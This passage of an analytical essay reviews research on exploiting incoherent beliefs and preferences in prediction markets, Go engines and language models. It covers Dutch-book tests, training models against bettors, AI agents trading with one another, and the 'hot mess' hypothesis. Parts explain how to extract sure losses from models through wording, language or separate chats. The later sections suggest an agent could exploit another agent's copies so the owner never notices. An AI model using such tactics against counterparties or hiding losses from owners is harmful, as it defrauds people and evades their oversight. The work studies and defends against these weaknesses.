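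This tool allows a natural comparison between exploiters with different access. A trader with all three "No" contracts can hand them in and receive $2 immediately. A trader who buys all three "Yes" contracts for 95 cents is just as certain to receive $1, but has to wait until the election is over. In sampled hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 episodes of mispricing in the direction the tool supports and 2,098 in the direction it doesn't. In their analysis of durations, more than half of the episodes lasted at least 50 minutes. Anyone could see these inconsistencies, but exploiting them would have tied up money for a small gain.

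Competition seems to have reduced profits where traders could use the tool. The median gain per conversion was about $1 until July 2024, 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and 8 cents by early 2026. Gebele and colleagues attribute a total of $1.12 million to the two strategies, nearly all of it from conversions. They exclude another $382,000 that three accounts made in seven minutes in December 2025, which they suspect was a coordinated transfer.

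Few arbitrage opportunities may remain in sports markets. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) examined over 75 million snapshots of the offers on 173 basketball games in February and March 2026. Within single markets, they found seven usable opportunities, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. Some of those seven may not have been real, given what Gebele and colleagues found about the data feed.

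Cheng and colleagues found 290 chances to profit from inconsistent prices in linked markets. A team that wins by at least two points has also won, so a contract on the larger victory should never cost more than one on any victory. When it does, a trader can buy "the favourite wins" and "the favourite doesn't win by two or more" for less than $1 together, and at least one must pay $1. Most of these gaps opened in the last minutes of a game, when a single basket can change the odds sharply. The median return was about 1%, and in roughly three quarters of cases only about 15 contracts were available, so the typical profit was around 15 cents. Each round of data collection took several seconds, so the study would have missed any gap that opened and closed between readings.

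Of these cases, only Polymarket involves incoherence in the sense of the Dutch Book theorem, and even that incoherence may not belong to any one agent. Two traders with coherent beliefs could produce it if one offered a cheap contract on the first candidate and the other offered one on the second. The prices support a conditional version of Yudkowsky's second claim, that optimisation removes losses that are easy to avoid. Inconsistencies are rare and brief where capable exploiters can make money from them, and they persist where the same exploiters can't.

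### A weakness in human perception

Machines have also found weaknesses in people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), researchers used machine-learning models to make small changes to images and then asked people to classify them. The changes influenced people's answers, though far less than they influenced the machines'. People presumably had this sensitivity before neural networks existed, but researchers needed machines to find the particular changes that trigger it.

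The experiment is only weak evidence about exploitation, because it tested people's perception rather than their preferences, and nobody ended up worse off by their own preferences. The researchers did not test practical uses, although they found it concerning that machine-generated changes can alter human perception. To show that a machine can exploit incoherent human preferences, an experiment would have to let the machine choose what to offer people and measure whether they end up worse off by their own standards.

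### What carries over to advanced AI

The attackers in the poker and Go experiments had unusually good conditions. KataGo's adversary trained against a copy of KataGo that never changed, got a clear result after every game and faced no penalty for losing. Someone trying to cheat a company's purchasing agent would rarely have these advantages unless they could download the same model and practise in private. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could also develop a method on a public system and use it on a closed one.

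The narrowness of Go helps both attacker and defender. The attacker can easily recognise a win, and millions of practice games are easy to run. But Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because they expected it to be easy to defend. The attacker can make only legal moves, and a defender doesn't have to sacrifice normal performance to become more robust, since both amount to winning games. An AI agent that reads emails and negotiates contracts faces a much wider range of possible attacks, but its attackers may have to wait weeks to learn whether one worked. We can't tell from Go which effect is larger.

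Defenders who can retrain their systems are better off than KataGo's win rates suggest. Each time Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against a fixed attack, it learned to beat that attack in nearly every game. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. If a company can detect an attack and retrain its system within a day, an attacker who needs a month to find each new method may not make a profit. Retraining doesn't help when an attacker needs to succeed only once, for example to empty an account. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still learning, which would also deny the attacker a fixed target.

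These examples don't show how common such flaws are, because most are cases in which someone searched and succeeded. Cepheus shows that a system can be almost impossible for anyone to exploit, at least in a game small enough to solve. For larger problems, performance far above the human level, even over years of public use, doesn't rule out a weakness that a dedicated search could find.

Defenders of Yudkowsky's thesis can fairly reply that KataGo isn't the kind of agent he had in mind. His argument concerns optimisation that is both strong and general, and KataGo can't think about why it lost or learn from the defeat unless someone retrains it. People can easily explain the ring attack to a novice, who then knows how to avoid it. An AI system that could learn as generally as a person might need only one defeat, or a description of someone else's. But it would still need one or the other,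 and an attacker who had privately found a different flaw would have no reason to reveal it before exploiting it.

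## Language models facing machine bettors and other AI agents

Language models will give a probability for almost any claim, so a researcher can treat their answers as betting prices and search them for Dutch books. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, predicted that such books would exist. They reported that ChatGPT was open to Dutch books because it failed to recognise when two sentences meant the same thing. Later studies measured how often Dutch books occur and how much a bettor could win. The researcher collects a model's probabilities and calculates what a bettor would earn if the model had to buy and sell contracts at those prices, though no money changes hands. The result depends heavily on how the bettor is allowed to ask its questions.

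### Separate conversations

*From Prompts to Posteriors* asked three models pairs and series of related questions about future events. In one chat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026. In another, it gave an 88% chance that China would not. A bettor who sold the model a $1 contract on each claim at those odds would receive $1.23 and pay out $1 either way. The same model gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's shares would close below $150 at some point in 2026, and a 90% chance that they would close below $140, although any price below $140 is also below $150.

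When each question had its own chat, the models failed more than half of the tests for almost every rule of probability in the study. When the questions followed one another in a single chat, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4, a smaller open model, failed one test in 30. So the models could apply the rules when the chat included their earlier answers.

These rates count every violation, however small. A model whose answers vary by a percentage point or two between chats would fail often, but a bettor couldn't make much profit from it. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured the profit itself for fifteen models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

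They showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return, which had to fall into one of four ranges. Taking one, two or three of the ranges at a time gives 14 possible events. The researchers asked about each event in a separate session, then used a standard optimisation method to find the bets with the highest sure profit, allowing a total of one contract. In one case, the model gave these probabilities:

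| Next day's return, in standard deviations | Probability | Bettor's trade |
|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 40.00% | Buys a third of a contract |
| Between 0 and 1 | 38.33% | Buys a third of a contract |
| Between −1 and 1 | 81.67% | Sells a third of a contract |

The two purchases cost about 26.1 cents and the sale brings in about 27.2 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps about 1.1 cents.

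The average sure profit ranged from 0.2 cents per contract for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. None of the newer models was more coherent on this test than GPT-OSS-120B. More coherent models tended to make more accurate forecasts, but the differences in accuracy were far smaller. Someone who chose a model by its forecasting record could easily overlook a hundredfold difference in the sure profit a bettor could make from it.

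Most of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence wasn't random. The model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, and averaging its answers reduced the incoherence only a little. How the questions were asked mattered much more. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events in one query, the sure profit fell to about what rounding alone would produce. Adding a remark from the person asking usually raised the profit. The largest increases came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and from a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, but even a mention of that morning's coffee had a measurable effect. Each remark was used for all 14 questions, so a bettor who could choose a different one for each question would do at least as well, and perhaps much better.

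Extra information didn't reliably help either. The model became more coherent when it was given a count of how many past returns fell into each range, but less coherent when it was told to do the counting itself or was shown a news headline about the company.

The bettor made more money when questions linked several events. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks, adding events that involved both raised the average profit by about a quarter of a cent per contract. In another test, they kept the number of questions fixed and varied only how tightly logic connected them. The tightly connected sets were more profitable, as we would expect from the ladder of traders. However, all of these results concern stock returns, and the experiments with wording used only GPT-OSS-120B.

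### Why a perfect imitator is exploitable

Dragonevskiy offers a reason why models might contradict themselves across contexts. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of existing text, which amounts to imitating the people who wrote it. He proves that even a perfect imitator is exploitable if those writers disagree and their style reveals which side they are on.

Suppose the training text contains 200 passages about whether one river is longer than another. Half of the authors say it is and half say it isn't, and each author is perfectly consistent. But the two groups tend to write differently:

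| | Formal passages | Casual passages |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who say yes | 80 | 20 |
| Authors who say no | 20 | 80 |

A perfect imitator gives "yes" a probability of 80% when the question is formal and 20% when it is casual. A bettor asks formally and sells the imitator a contract on "yes" for 80 cents, then asks casually and buys the same contract back for 20 cents. The two trades cancel, so the bettor keeps 60 cents whatever the correct answer is.

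In general, if a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of each group's passages are in its usual style, the imitator's two prices differ by ρ, and the bettor earns ρ on each pair of contracts. Here the fraction is 0.8, so ρ is 0.6. If style reveals nothing about the author, ρ is zero and the profit disappears. A larger model or more text of the same kind wouldn't reduce the profit, because the model already copies the text perfectly. Its training rewards good predictions in each context without comparing its answers across contexts.

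The bettor profits whether or not the imitator is being reasonable. One could argue that it is, because a formal style in the training text is evidence that the author says yes. Dragonevskiy accepts this but points out that the evidence is worthless once the model is in use, because the person asking can choose any style, and the choice has nothing to do with rivers.

The theorem describes models trained only to imitate, but developers usually train their models further, for example by rewarding correct answers. Rewarding the correct answer in both styles pushes a model toward giving the same answer in both. So the gap should be narrowest for facts that were checked in later training and widest for obscure or unsettled questions, where a bettor would want to look first.

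### Small models asked in two languages

Dragonevskiy tested four open models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. He read the probability that each model gave to each possible first word of its answer, instead of asking it for a number. He had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median sure profit within one question format was below 5 cents per contract. The medians ranged from zero to 2.4 cents.

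He then looked through the data again and found larger profits that the medians had concealed. Some came from asking about the same claim in two formats, a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English:

| Model | Average sure profit per contract | Claims with a profit above 25 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 15.1 cents | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 2.1 cents | 4% |
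| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6.4 cents | 13% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 7.0 cents | 7.5% |

Others came from claims and their negations, on which the smallest model's median loss in Russian was 47 cents per contract. The maximum loss is 50 cents, which occurs when a model is certain that a claim and its negation are both true, or that both are false.

These results fit the imitation theorem, but they are weaker evidence than a planned test would have been, because Dragonevskiy found the pattern only after his planned test had given the opposite result. His methods also caused some of the apparent incoherence. In his first run, the letter for one answer option matched the beginning of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the model's answers, and he had to discard the results.

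The largest model's inconsistencies were mostly in a few subjects. It was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities and about who is older than whom, but a bettor could typically make 43 cents per contract on its comparisons of mountains and 48 cents on rivers. According to Dragonevskiy, the model is uncertain about these subjects.

The model did well elsewhere because it gave almost every claim a probability close to 0 or 1, whatever the kind of question. A model that is certain of a claim and equally certain that its negation is false will pass the negation test, even if the claim is false. Dragonevskiy calls this "confident degeneration" and concludes that part of the apparent improvement with size is overconfidence. SmolLM3 didn't show this pattern. It was much more confident about real things than about invented ones, as it should be.

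An overconfident model can lose heavily to anyone better informed. A coherence test won't reveal this danger, because the model's probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. If the model is 99% sure of a false claim, it will pay up to 99 cents for a contract that pays $1 only if the claim is true.

### Training a model against its exploiter

Dragonevskiy also tried to remove the flaws by training the smallest Qwen model against a bettor. Whenever the model's probabilities allowed a sure profit, the training penalised it by the amount the best possible bet would earn. The median profit on negations fell from 24 cents per contract to 0.3 cents. But in two of the four runs, the model became coherent in a way that made it less accurate, and its answers to questions that required a chain of comparisons were no better than guesses. In one version of this failure, it gave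 every claim a probability of 50%, which no bettor can exploit by logic but which gives the user no information.

Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities mostly solved the problem. Eight of ten new runs were stable by the standard he had set, and the model answered 85% of factual questions correctly, compared with 83% for one trained without the bettor. Profits across the two question formats fell to about 4 cents, compared with nearly 12 without the bettor. When he applied the same settings to the 7-billion-parameter model, one run in four went badly wrong.

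In these runs, Dragonevskiy had programmed the bettor with the right formulas. He then replaced it with a small neural network that had to learn which bets work. It could divide its stake among eight sets of bets, four genuine and four decoys that linked unrelated claims. Its inputs included the prices and superficial features, such as how many words two claims shared, but not which sets were genuine. By the end, it was putting about 75% of its stake on the genuine sets, up from 50%. The model that trained against it became about as coherent as the one that trained against the programmed bettor.

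A machine can therefore learn to recognise profitable inconsistencies without a list of logical rules. But Dragonevskiy had written all eight sets himself, so the network didn't discover any kind of flaw that a person hadn't already thought of.

A repair is more useful if it also works against bettors who weren't part of the training. Dragonevskiy trained a model from another family, Phi-3.5, against negations worded with one Russian phrase and then tested it on a different phrase. Most of the protection carried over. The model's median loss rose from almost nothing to about half a cent, compared with 12.6 cents for a version that hadn't trained against the bettor. But the model in the first experiment made no clear progress on claims joined by "and", which its training had left out.

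*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) reports similar difficulties with a repair that left the model unchanged. It measures consistency by the profit a trader can guarantee against an automated market maker, whose prices start at the model's probabilities and move against the trader with each purchase. If a model gives 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation, the trader is sure to make about 0.01 units. If the two probabilities are 89% and 1%, their sum is also off by ten points, but the profit is nearly 0.06 units, because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones in cents per contract, since the trader faces different limits.

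Paleka and colleagues counted a model as failing a check if the profit was at least 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting websites and 56% of the checks that only rephrased a question.

The repair is to ask the model the related question as well, work out the trader's best prices, and use those instead. A model that gave 50% and 60% would end up with roughly 45% and 55%. This made GPT-4o mini's answers more consistent on the repaired rules, but it did not reliably improve consistency on other rules or the accuracy of the forecasts. An exploiter who knew which rules the developers had repaired could bet on the others.

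Both studies support the narrower reading of the claim that optimisation removes losses. Repairs removed the losses they targeted, and close variants of them, but gave much less protection against a bettor who used a different kind of logic. Paleka and colleagues suggest using an adversary that generates new checks wherever it predicts the model will do badly. Developers would then repair a wider range of flaws, but only those the adversary can find.

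### Choosing between investments

Preferences can be inconsistent, just as probabilities can. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Their rankings were transitive in all or nearly all cases, so a trader would rarely find a circle of preferences like the traveller's among three cities. They also preferred investments with higher returns and lower risk.

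The models did much worse when the presentation changed. Moving an investment to a different place in the list could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third investment that was worse than both others could change how strongly the model preferred one of those two over the other. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences varies, which affects choices only when two options are nearly equal.

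A model can't lose much from a single choice between nearly equal options, but a trader who controls the order of the options may be able to repeat the choice. Suppose a model holds investment A and considers investment B equally good, but values whichever is listed first $2 more. The trader lists B first and charges $1 to switch, and the model accepts. The trader then lists A first, and the model pays another $1 to switch back. The model has its original investment back and has lost $2, although it would pass any test of transitivity that kept the order fixed. Buchanan and Foster's experiment used single choices without fees, so it didn't test whether a model would keep paying.

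### Who could have found these flaws

The studies gave their testers different kinds of access, and not all of the flaws needed a machine to find them:

| Study | The tester's access | Could an unaided person find the flaw? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Prompts to Posteriors* | Related questions in separate chats | Yes, at a glance | Three models from 2024 to 2026 |
| Andrews and Sarkar | One question per session, with control of the wording | Usually, with some addition; finding the best bets across several days would need a computer | Fifteen, including some from mid-2026 |
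| Dragonevskiy | Probabilities from inside the model, several formats, and the ability to retrain it | Yes, by asking twice, though not its exact size | Open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters |
| Paleka and colleagues | Thousands of sets of related questions, each question asked separately | Yes, one set at a time | Models from 2024 |
| Buchanan and Foster | Control of the menu, with internal scores or repeated answers | Yes, with patience | Twelve models available in June 2026, answering without reasoning |

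People could have found nearly all of these flaws, so the models fail the human benchmark. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's thesis, which is about agents shaped much further by strong, general optimisation. The studies also don't show that language models have flaws that only machines can exploit. Using machines mainly made the search faster. Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers and found the best bets for every set of them. No person would do that by hand, because the profit was only a fifth of a cent.

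A bettor's access to the model mattered more than its intelligence. A person who can open two chats may find a contradiction that a much cleverer bettor would miss if it had to ask everything in one chat. Anyone who reports that a model is coherent should therefore say whether the tester could start new conversations, change the language and choose the wording.

### When the other party is an AI agent

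The bettors in these experiments had an easy task because the model quoted a price for every bet and could not refuse a trade. In practice, an AI agent can profit from another only by getting it to commit real money on terms that the other agent's owner will honour. Such dealings are no longer hypothetical. Buchanan and Foster cite work on models that negotiate for people and advise households on saving and investing. They warn that if a model's choices are cyclic, the person it acts for loses money to the counterparty.

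However, an agent that gets a bad deal isn't necessarily incoherent. Suppose someone considers their bicycle worth $100 and has an AI agent sell it to a buyer who would pay up to $160. Any price between those two leaves both people better off, and splitting the difference would mean $130. Here are three ways in which the seller's agent could do badly:

| What the agent does | Result for the owner | Likely explanation |
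|---|---|---|
| Sells for $105 | Gains $5 instead of $30 | Weak bargaining |
| Sells for $90 | Loses $10 | A mistake, a deception or a disregarded instruction |
| Sells for $105 and buys the bicycle back for $120 | Loses $15 and still has the bicycle | Incoherence, unless something changed in between |

A perfectly coherent agent could still sell the bicycle for $105 if it were bad at guessing how much the buyer would pay. This would be more likely if the buyer were a stronger model, but the loss would come from the difference in skill. Even selling the bicycle and then buying it back might be sensible if the agent learned after the sale that it was a collector's item.

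If an experiment has a strong model negotiate with a weak one and reports only that the weak one got worse prices, we can't tell how much of the loss came from incoherence. To find out, the researchers would need to know what the weak model values apart from the negotiation. They could infer its valuations from a series of fixed choices with no opponent, then check whether the negotiated trades left it worse off by those valuations. They could also replace the weak model with a simple program that has the same information and consistent valuations. Any loss that the program also suffers can't be due to incoherence.

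An agent can also cost its owner money by having coherent preferences that aren't the owner's. All the models that Buchanan and Foster tested were averse to risk, but to different degrees depending on which company had made them. They score an investment as μ − βR, where μ is the expected return, R is the average squared return (the variance plus μ²) and β measures aversion to risk. One of their examples offers these two portfolios:

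| | Expected return | Standard deviation | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 5% | 10% | 0.0125 |
| Option B | 12% | 20% | 0.0544 |

The two scores are equal when β = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.0544 − 0.0125), or about 1.67. A model picks A if its β is higher than this and B if it is lower. If the model's β is 2 and its owner's is 1, then on an investment of $10,000 the owner gives up $700 a year in expected return for extra safety they didn't want. Another AI agent might profit by buying risky assets cheaply from such a model, and every trade would look good to both agents. Buchanan and Foster found that further training can set a model's β very precisely to a chosen target, so an owner who knows about the mismatch may be able to correct it.

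An agent's owner may well not know that it is being exploited. If the agent sells a $100 bicycle for $105, the owner sees a small gain, and would learn that the agent had bargained badly only by finding out what a better agent would have got. The loss is easier to see if the agent sells the bicycle and then buys it back for more, because the owner ends up with the same bicycle and less money. But if a company runs many copies of an agent, one copy may sell the item and another buy it back. Each copy's record then shows an ordinary trade, and only someone who compares the two will see the loss. Models contradict themselves much more between conversations than within one, so an exploiter would do best by trading with separate copies, which is also when the owner is least likely to notice.

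### Why AI agents may leave each other's flaws alone

An agent can protect itself from many sure losses by charging a margin, such as buying a contract only at one cent below its own probability and selling only at one cent above. Each trade is then one cent worse for the bettor. Andrews and Sarkar sampled two stocks on each of 50 dates, and GPT-OSS-120B allowed a sure profit of at least one cent in only 6 of these 100 cases. The one-cent margin would have removed any sure profit in the other 94. Mistral Small 3.2 would have needed an average margin of about 20 cents, which would also drive away most honest customers.

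Dragonevskiy restates a general rule from earlier work on probability. If an agent quotes separate buying and selling prices, nobody can make a sure profit from it as long as some coherent set of probabilities fits between those prices. An agent can therefore be quite muddled about the exact probabilities and still be safe from a sure loss, provided it knows roughly how muddled it is. It can also refuse to trade. But a shop's sales agent has to quote prices to strangers, and it loses some business whenever it refuses a trade or widens its margin.

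Reputation gives a potential exploiter a reason for restraint. Suppose a supplier's agent could take $300 from a customer's agent through circular trades, with a 50% chance that the customer would notice and leave. If the customer's future business is worth $1,000, the expected loss is $500, which is more than the trades would bring in. The trades become worthwhile if the chance of discovery is below 30%, if the supplier can return under another name, or if one exploit would bring in more than all the future business. We can't predict the outcome from Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, because it allows both cooperation and very unequal gains.

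Two agents that run on the same model will often have the same flaws. If the developer has trained the model not to exploit a counterparty's mistakes, neither agent should do so. They may also recognise that any trick one can use on the other would work equally well in reverse. But each owner has a private copy of the opponent to practise on, as KataGo's attackers did. An owner who can retrain the model may also be able to weaken that training, much as Buchanan and Foster adjusted a model's attitude to risk.

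Owners could agree not to exploit each other's agents, or a trading platform could forbid such exploitation. But every step of a money pump is a voluntary trade, so it is hard to say which one was the violation. A rule about the trades' combined result would be easier to enforce. For example, a platform could cancel any set of trades made within a day that left one party with the same goods and less money. The platform would need to see all the trades, know which accounts belonged to the same owner, and make an exception for people who had changed their minds or received new information.

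It may also be more profitable to report a flaw than to use it. Suppose an exploit would take $2,000 from its victim but cost the exploiter $300 in computation and fees. The exploiter would gain only $1,700, so both do better if the victim pays $1,850 to learn about the flaw and repairs it. Two agents that expect to deal with each other for years might sell each other such reports. But the victim has to pay before it knows whether the flaw is real, unless the other side agrees to be paid afterwards. It also has to trust that nobody will sell the information to someone else before it finishes the repair. And the payments would encourage agents to search for flaws in each other, including some that nobody would otherwise have found.

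## Unusual situations and losses without an exploiter

Suppose a hospital has an AI agent that buys its surgical gloves. From years of purchasing records, the agent has learned two rules:

- If less than ten days' supply is left, order from whoever can deliver soonest, whatever the price.
- If an undelivered order costs over 20% more than last year's average price, cancel it and pay the cancellation fee.

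Both rules saved money in the records. Stock ran low only after miscounts, when prices happened to be normal. Prices jumped only when the storeroom was full, so the hospital could cancel and wait for them to fall. Then a flood closes the largest glove factory. Stock runs low and the price rises from $10 to $15 a box. The agent orders 1,000 boxes for $15,000, cancels the next morning for a $300 fee, then orders again because stock is still low. After 20 days of this, the hospital has spent $6,000 on fees and has no new gloves. The fees only cover the suppliers' costs, so nobody has gained.

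The agent is going in circles, like the traveller who pays for three taxi rides and ends up back in Berkeley. It prefers having the order when it checks the stock and not having it when it checks the price. This conflict existed before the flood but had never caused a loss. Training removes inconsistencies that cause losses in the situations it includes, but it didn't remove this one because the stock and price rules never applied on the same day.

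Testing each rule separately wouldn't reveal the problem. An agent with 50 such rules has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and most of these combinations may never occur in training.

Developers can also badly underestimate how often two rules will apply at the same time. Suppose stock was low on 1% of days in the records and prices were high on another 1%. If the two were independent, they would coincide on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, at an average cost of 3 cents a day. But a supply shock causes both at once. If one comes every five years and lasts 20 days, the average cost is about $3.30 a day, roughly 110 times as much. These figures include only the fees, and running out of gloves would harm a hospital more than the fees would.

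### Bad luck and deliberate steering

Nobody arranged the flood, but a dishonest supplier who knew about the two rules could do much more damage without one. Whenever stock was low, it would win the hospital's order by promising the fastest delivery, then make the agent cancel by charging 25% more than last year's average. With a 10% cancellation fee, it would collect $1,250 on an order of 1,000 boxes at $12.50 each. Stock is low on only three or four days a year, but if the supplier could also falsify the stock figures, it could do this on any day.

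The chance of a loss through bad luck depends on how often the situation arises, while the chance of a loss to an adversary depends on how hard it is to create the situation, or the parts of it that don't already exist. Past records give some idea of how often floods happen, but they are little help in predicting what a supplier will do when it has just discovered the rules. An adversary can't cause some situations, such as floods, but it can wait for one and then raise its fees.

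Bad luck can be worse than an adversary in one respect, because it can affect every copy of an agent at once. If 500 hospitals use the same agent, the flood costs them $3 million in fees by the end of the month, and their repeated orders may make the shortage look more severe. An adversary who attacks one hospital first risks alerting the developer, who can then fix the agent at the others.

### Predictions that disagree with their own future

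An agent's beliefs can also conflict with how it will update them when it learns something new. Suppose the hospital's agent thinks a delivery has a 60% chance of arriving on time. Tomorrow it will learn whether a port has reopened, which it considers 50% likely. If the port is open, it will raise its estimate for the delivery to 80%, and if not, it will lower it to 20%. By the agent's own probabilities, its estimate tomorrow will average 50%, but its estimate today is 60%.

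*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as coherent if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after an update. This property is local, meaning that it holds for a particular history (the data the model has already seen), target (what it is predicting) and update (what it is about to learn). The hospital's agent might be coherent about deliveries in an ordinary week but incoherent about them after a flood.

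The size of the disagreement is the total variation distance, D, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two predictions give to any event. Here D is 0.1, since the agent gives on-time delivery 60% today and expects to give it 50% on average tomorrow. If the agent has $110 and will trade at its own prices, a bookmaker can take $10 of it:

| The agent's trade | Today | Tomorrow, port open | Tomorrow, port closed |
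|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a contract that pays $100 if the delivery is on time | −$60 | | |
| Promises to pay tomorrow's price of that contract | +$50 | −$80 | −$20 |
| Sells an identical contract at tomorrow's price | | +$80 | +$20 |
| Total | −$10 | $0 | $0 |

The agent has bought one contract and sold an identical one, so the payouts cancel whether or not the delivery is on time. The bookmaker only has to notice that the agent charges $50 for a promise of tomorrow's price while paying $60 for the contract today.

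As with other Dutch books, larger stakes would mean larger losses, so Reason and colleagues limit the stakes. At every stage the agent must have enough money to cover the most it could owe on the contracts it has sold. In this example it has $100 left after today's trades and could owe $100 on the contract it sells tomorrow, so the stakes can't be any higher. They prove that under this limit the largest sure loss is D/(1 + D) of the agent's initial wealth, or about 9% for D = 0.1. Since D can't exceed 1, a bookmaker can never take more than half of that wealth in a single update. But if the same disagreement recurred at every update, ten rounds would cost the agent about 61% of its money.

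Without a bookmaker, the disagreement matters only if it changes what the agent does. To check this, Reason and colleagues replace the current prediction with the expected future one wherever it enters a decision. If the agent would still choose the same action, it is "action coherent", even if its predictions disagree.

Suppose an agent can afford only one of two tests on a batch of gloves that it thinks has a 50% chance of being defective. Each test is equally likely to come out either way. The agent wants the test that will remove the most uncertainty, measured in bits. An estimate of 50% has 1 bit of uncertainty, and an estimate of 0% or 100% has none.

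| | Estimate after one result | Estimate after the other | Uncertainty removed, starting from the current prediction | Uncertainty removed, starting from the expected future prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 90% | 90% | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Test B | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |

After test A, the agent will be 90% sure of a defect whatever the result, so it will learn nothing from the result. But the usual calculation starts from the current prediction of 50%, which makes test A look almost twice as good as test B. So the agent wastes its only test on A, even though nobody is exploiting it.

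In simulations, Reason and colleagues found losses of this kind. They gave a model 25 data points and had it choose 100 more, one at a time. The model updated using a common approximation to exact probability theory. When it started from its current prediction, it chose worse data than random selection would have. When the researchers changed only the starting point, to the expected future prediction, the model did nearly as well as one that updated exactly.

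They then compared eight approximate models on 1,000 simulated classification problems. The two calculations led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, and starting from the current prediction gave worse results on average for all eight. A model's degree of incoherence was a good guide to how much its calculations were distorted, but not to the loss from a changed decision, which depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were. For example, two of the models were about equally incoherent, but the loss from a disagreement was nearly nine times as large for one as for the other.

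Accuracy offers no such protection against a bookmaker, because the maximum sure loss depends only on D. An accurate model may therefore lose little through its own decisions and still lose heavily to someone who trades against it. Models can be both accurate and incoherent. Reason and colleagues found that TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, made the most accurate predictions on seven of eight real datasets. On the five that involved classification, it was at least ten times as incoherent as a simpler, generally less accurate method.

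None of these experiments involved language models, and all of the decisions were about which data to collect. But they show that incoherence can cause losses without an exploiter, and that the size of the losses is hard to predict from the amount of incoherence alone.

### The hot mess hypothesis

Some researchers doubt that more capable systems will be more coherent. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, now at Anthropic, proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

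The survey recorded opinions, and respondents may have understood "coherence" in different ways. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that the questions mixed whether an entity seems to pursue one fixed goal with whether it undermines itself. A thermostat is more coherent than Google in the first sense because it does only one thing, but that doesn't mean Google is wasting its efforts.

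Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. The total error is bias² + variance, and "error-incoherence" is the share of it that comes from variance. For instance, if the hospital needs 100 boxes of gloves, four agents might score as follows:

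| Boxes ordered in repeated runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 120 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 80 or 120, equally often | 0 | 400 | 100% |
| 99 or 101, equally often | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually running each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent.

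The effect of model size was less clear. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although theeventual trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger ones made smaller errors overall, but bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

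The LessWrong essay mainly criticizes the paper for switching between this technical measure and the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". An extremely capable system that made only tiny, random errors would score close to 100% on this measure, like the agent that orders 99 or 101 boxes, but it could still pursue a goal very effectively. The essay also argues that the results on model size are mixed at best and don't justify conclusions about superintelligent systems.

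One team member replied under the essay that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. Another defended the main findings, arguing that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the link with task length their most robust result and the relationship with intelligence inconsistent.

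Even the result on task length has another possible explanation. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a long chain of reasoning can probably make more answers to a question look plausible than a short one can. The extra variety would then come from the questions rather than the models. The models in the study were also at the frontier in summer 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

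Incoherence in this sense is different from exploitability. An agent that contradicts itself the same way every time has no variance. GPT-OSS-120B came close to this in the betting experiments, where its answers hardly varied but still allowed a sure profit. The hospital's agent would also have no variance if every copy ordered and cancelled on the same days. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random varies constantly, but no opponent can exploit that. A comment under the LessWrong essay makes the same point about optimal play in games generally.

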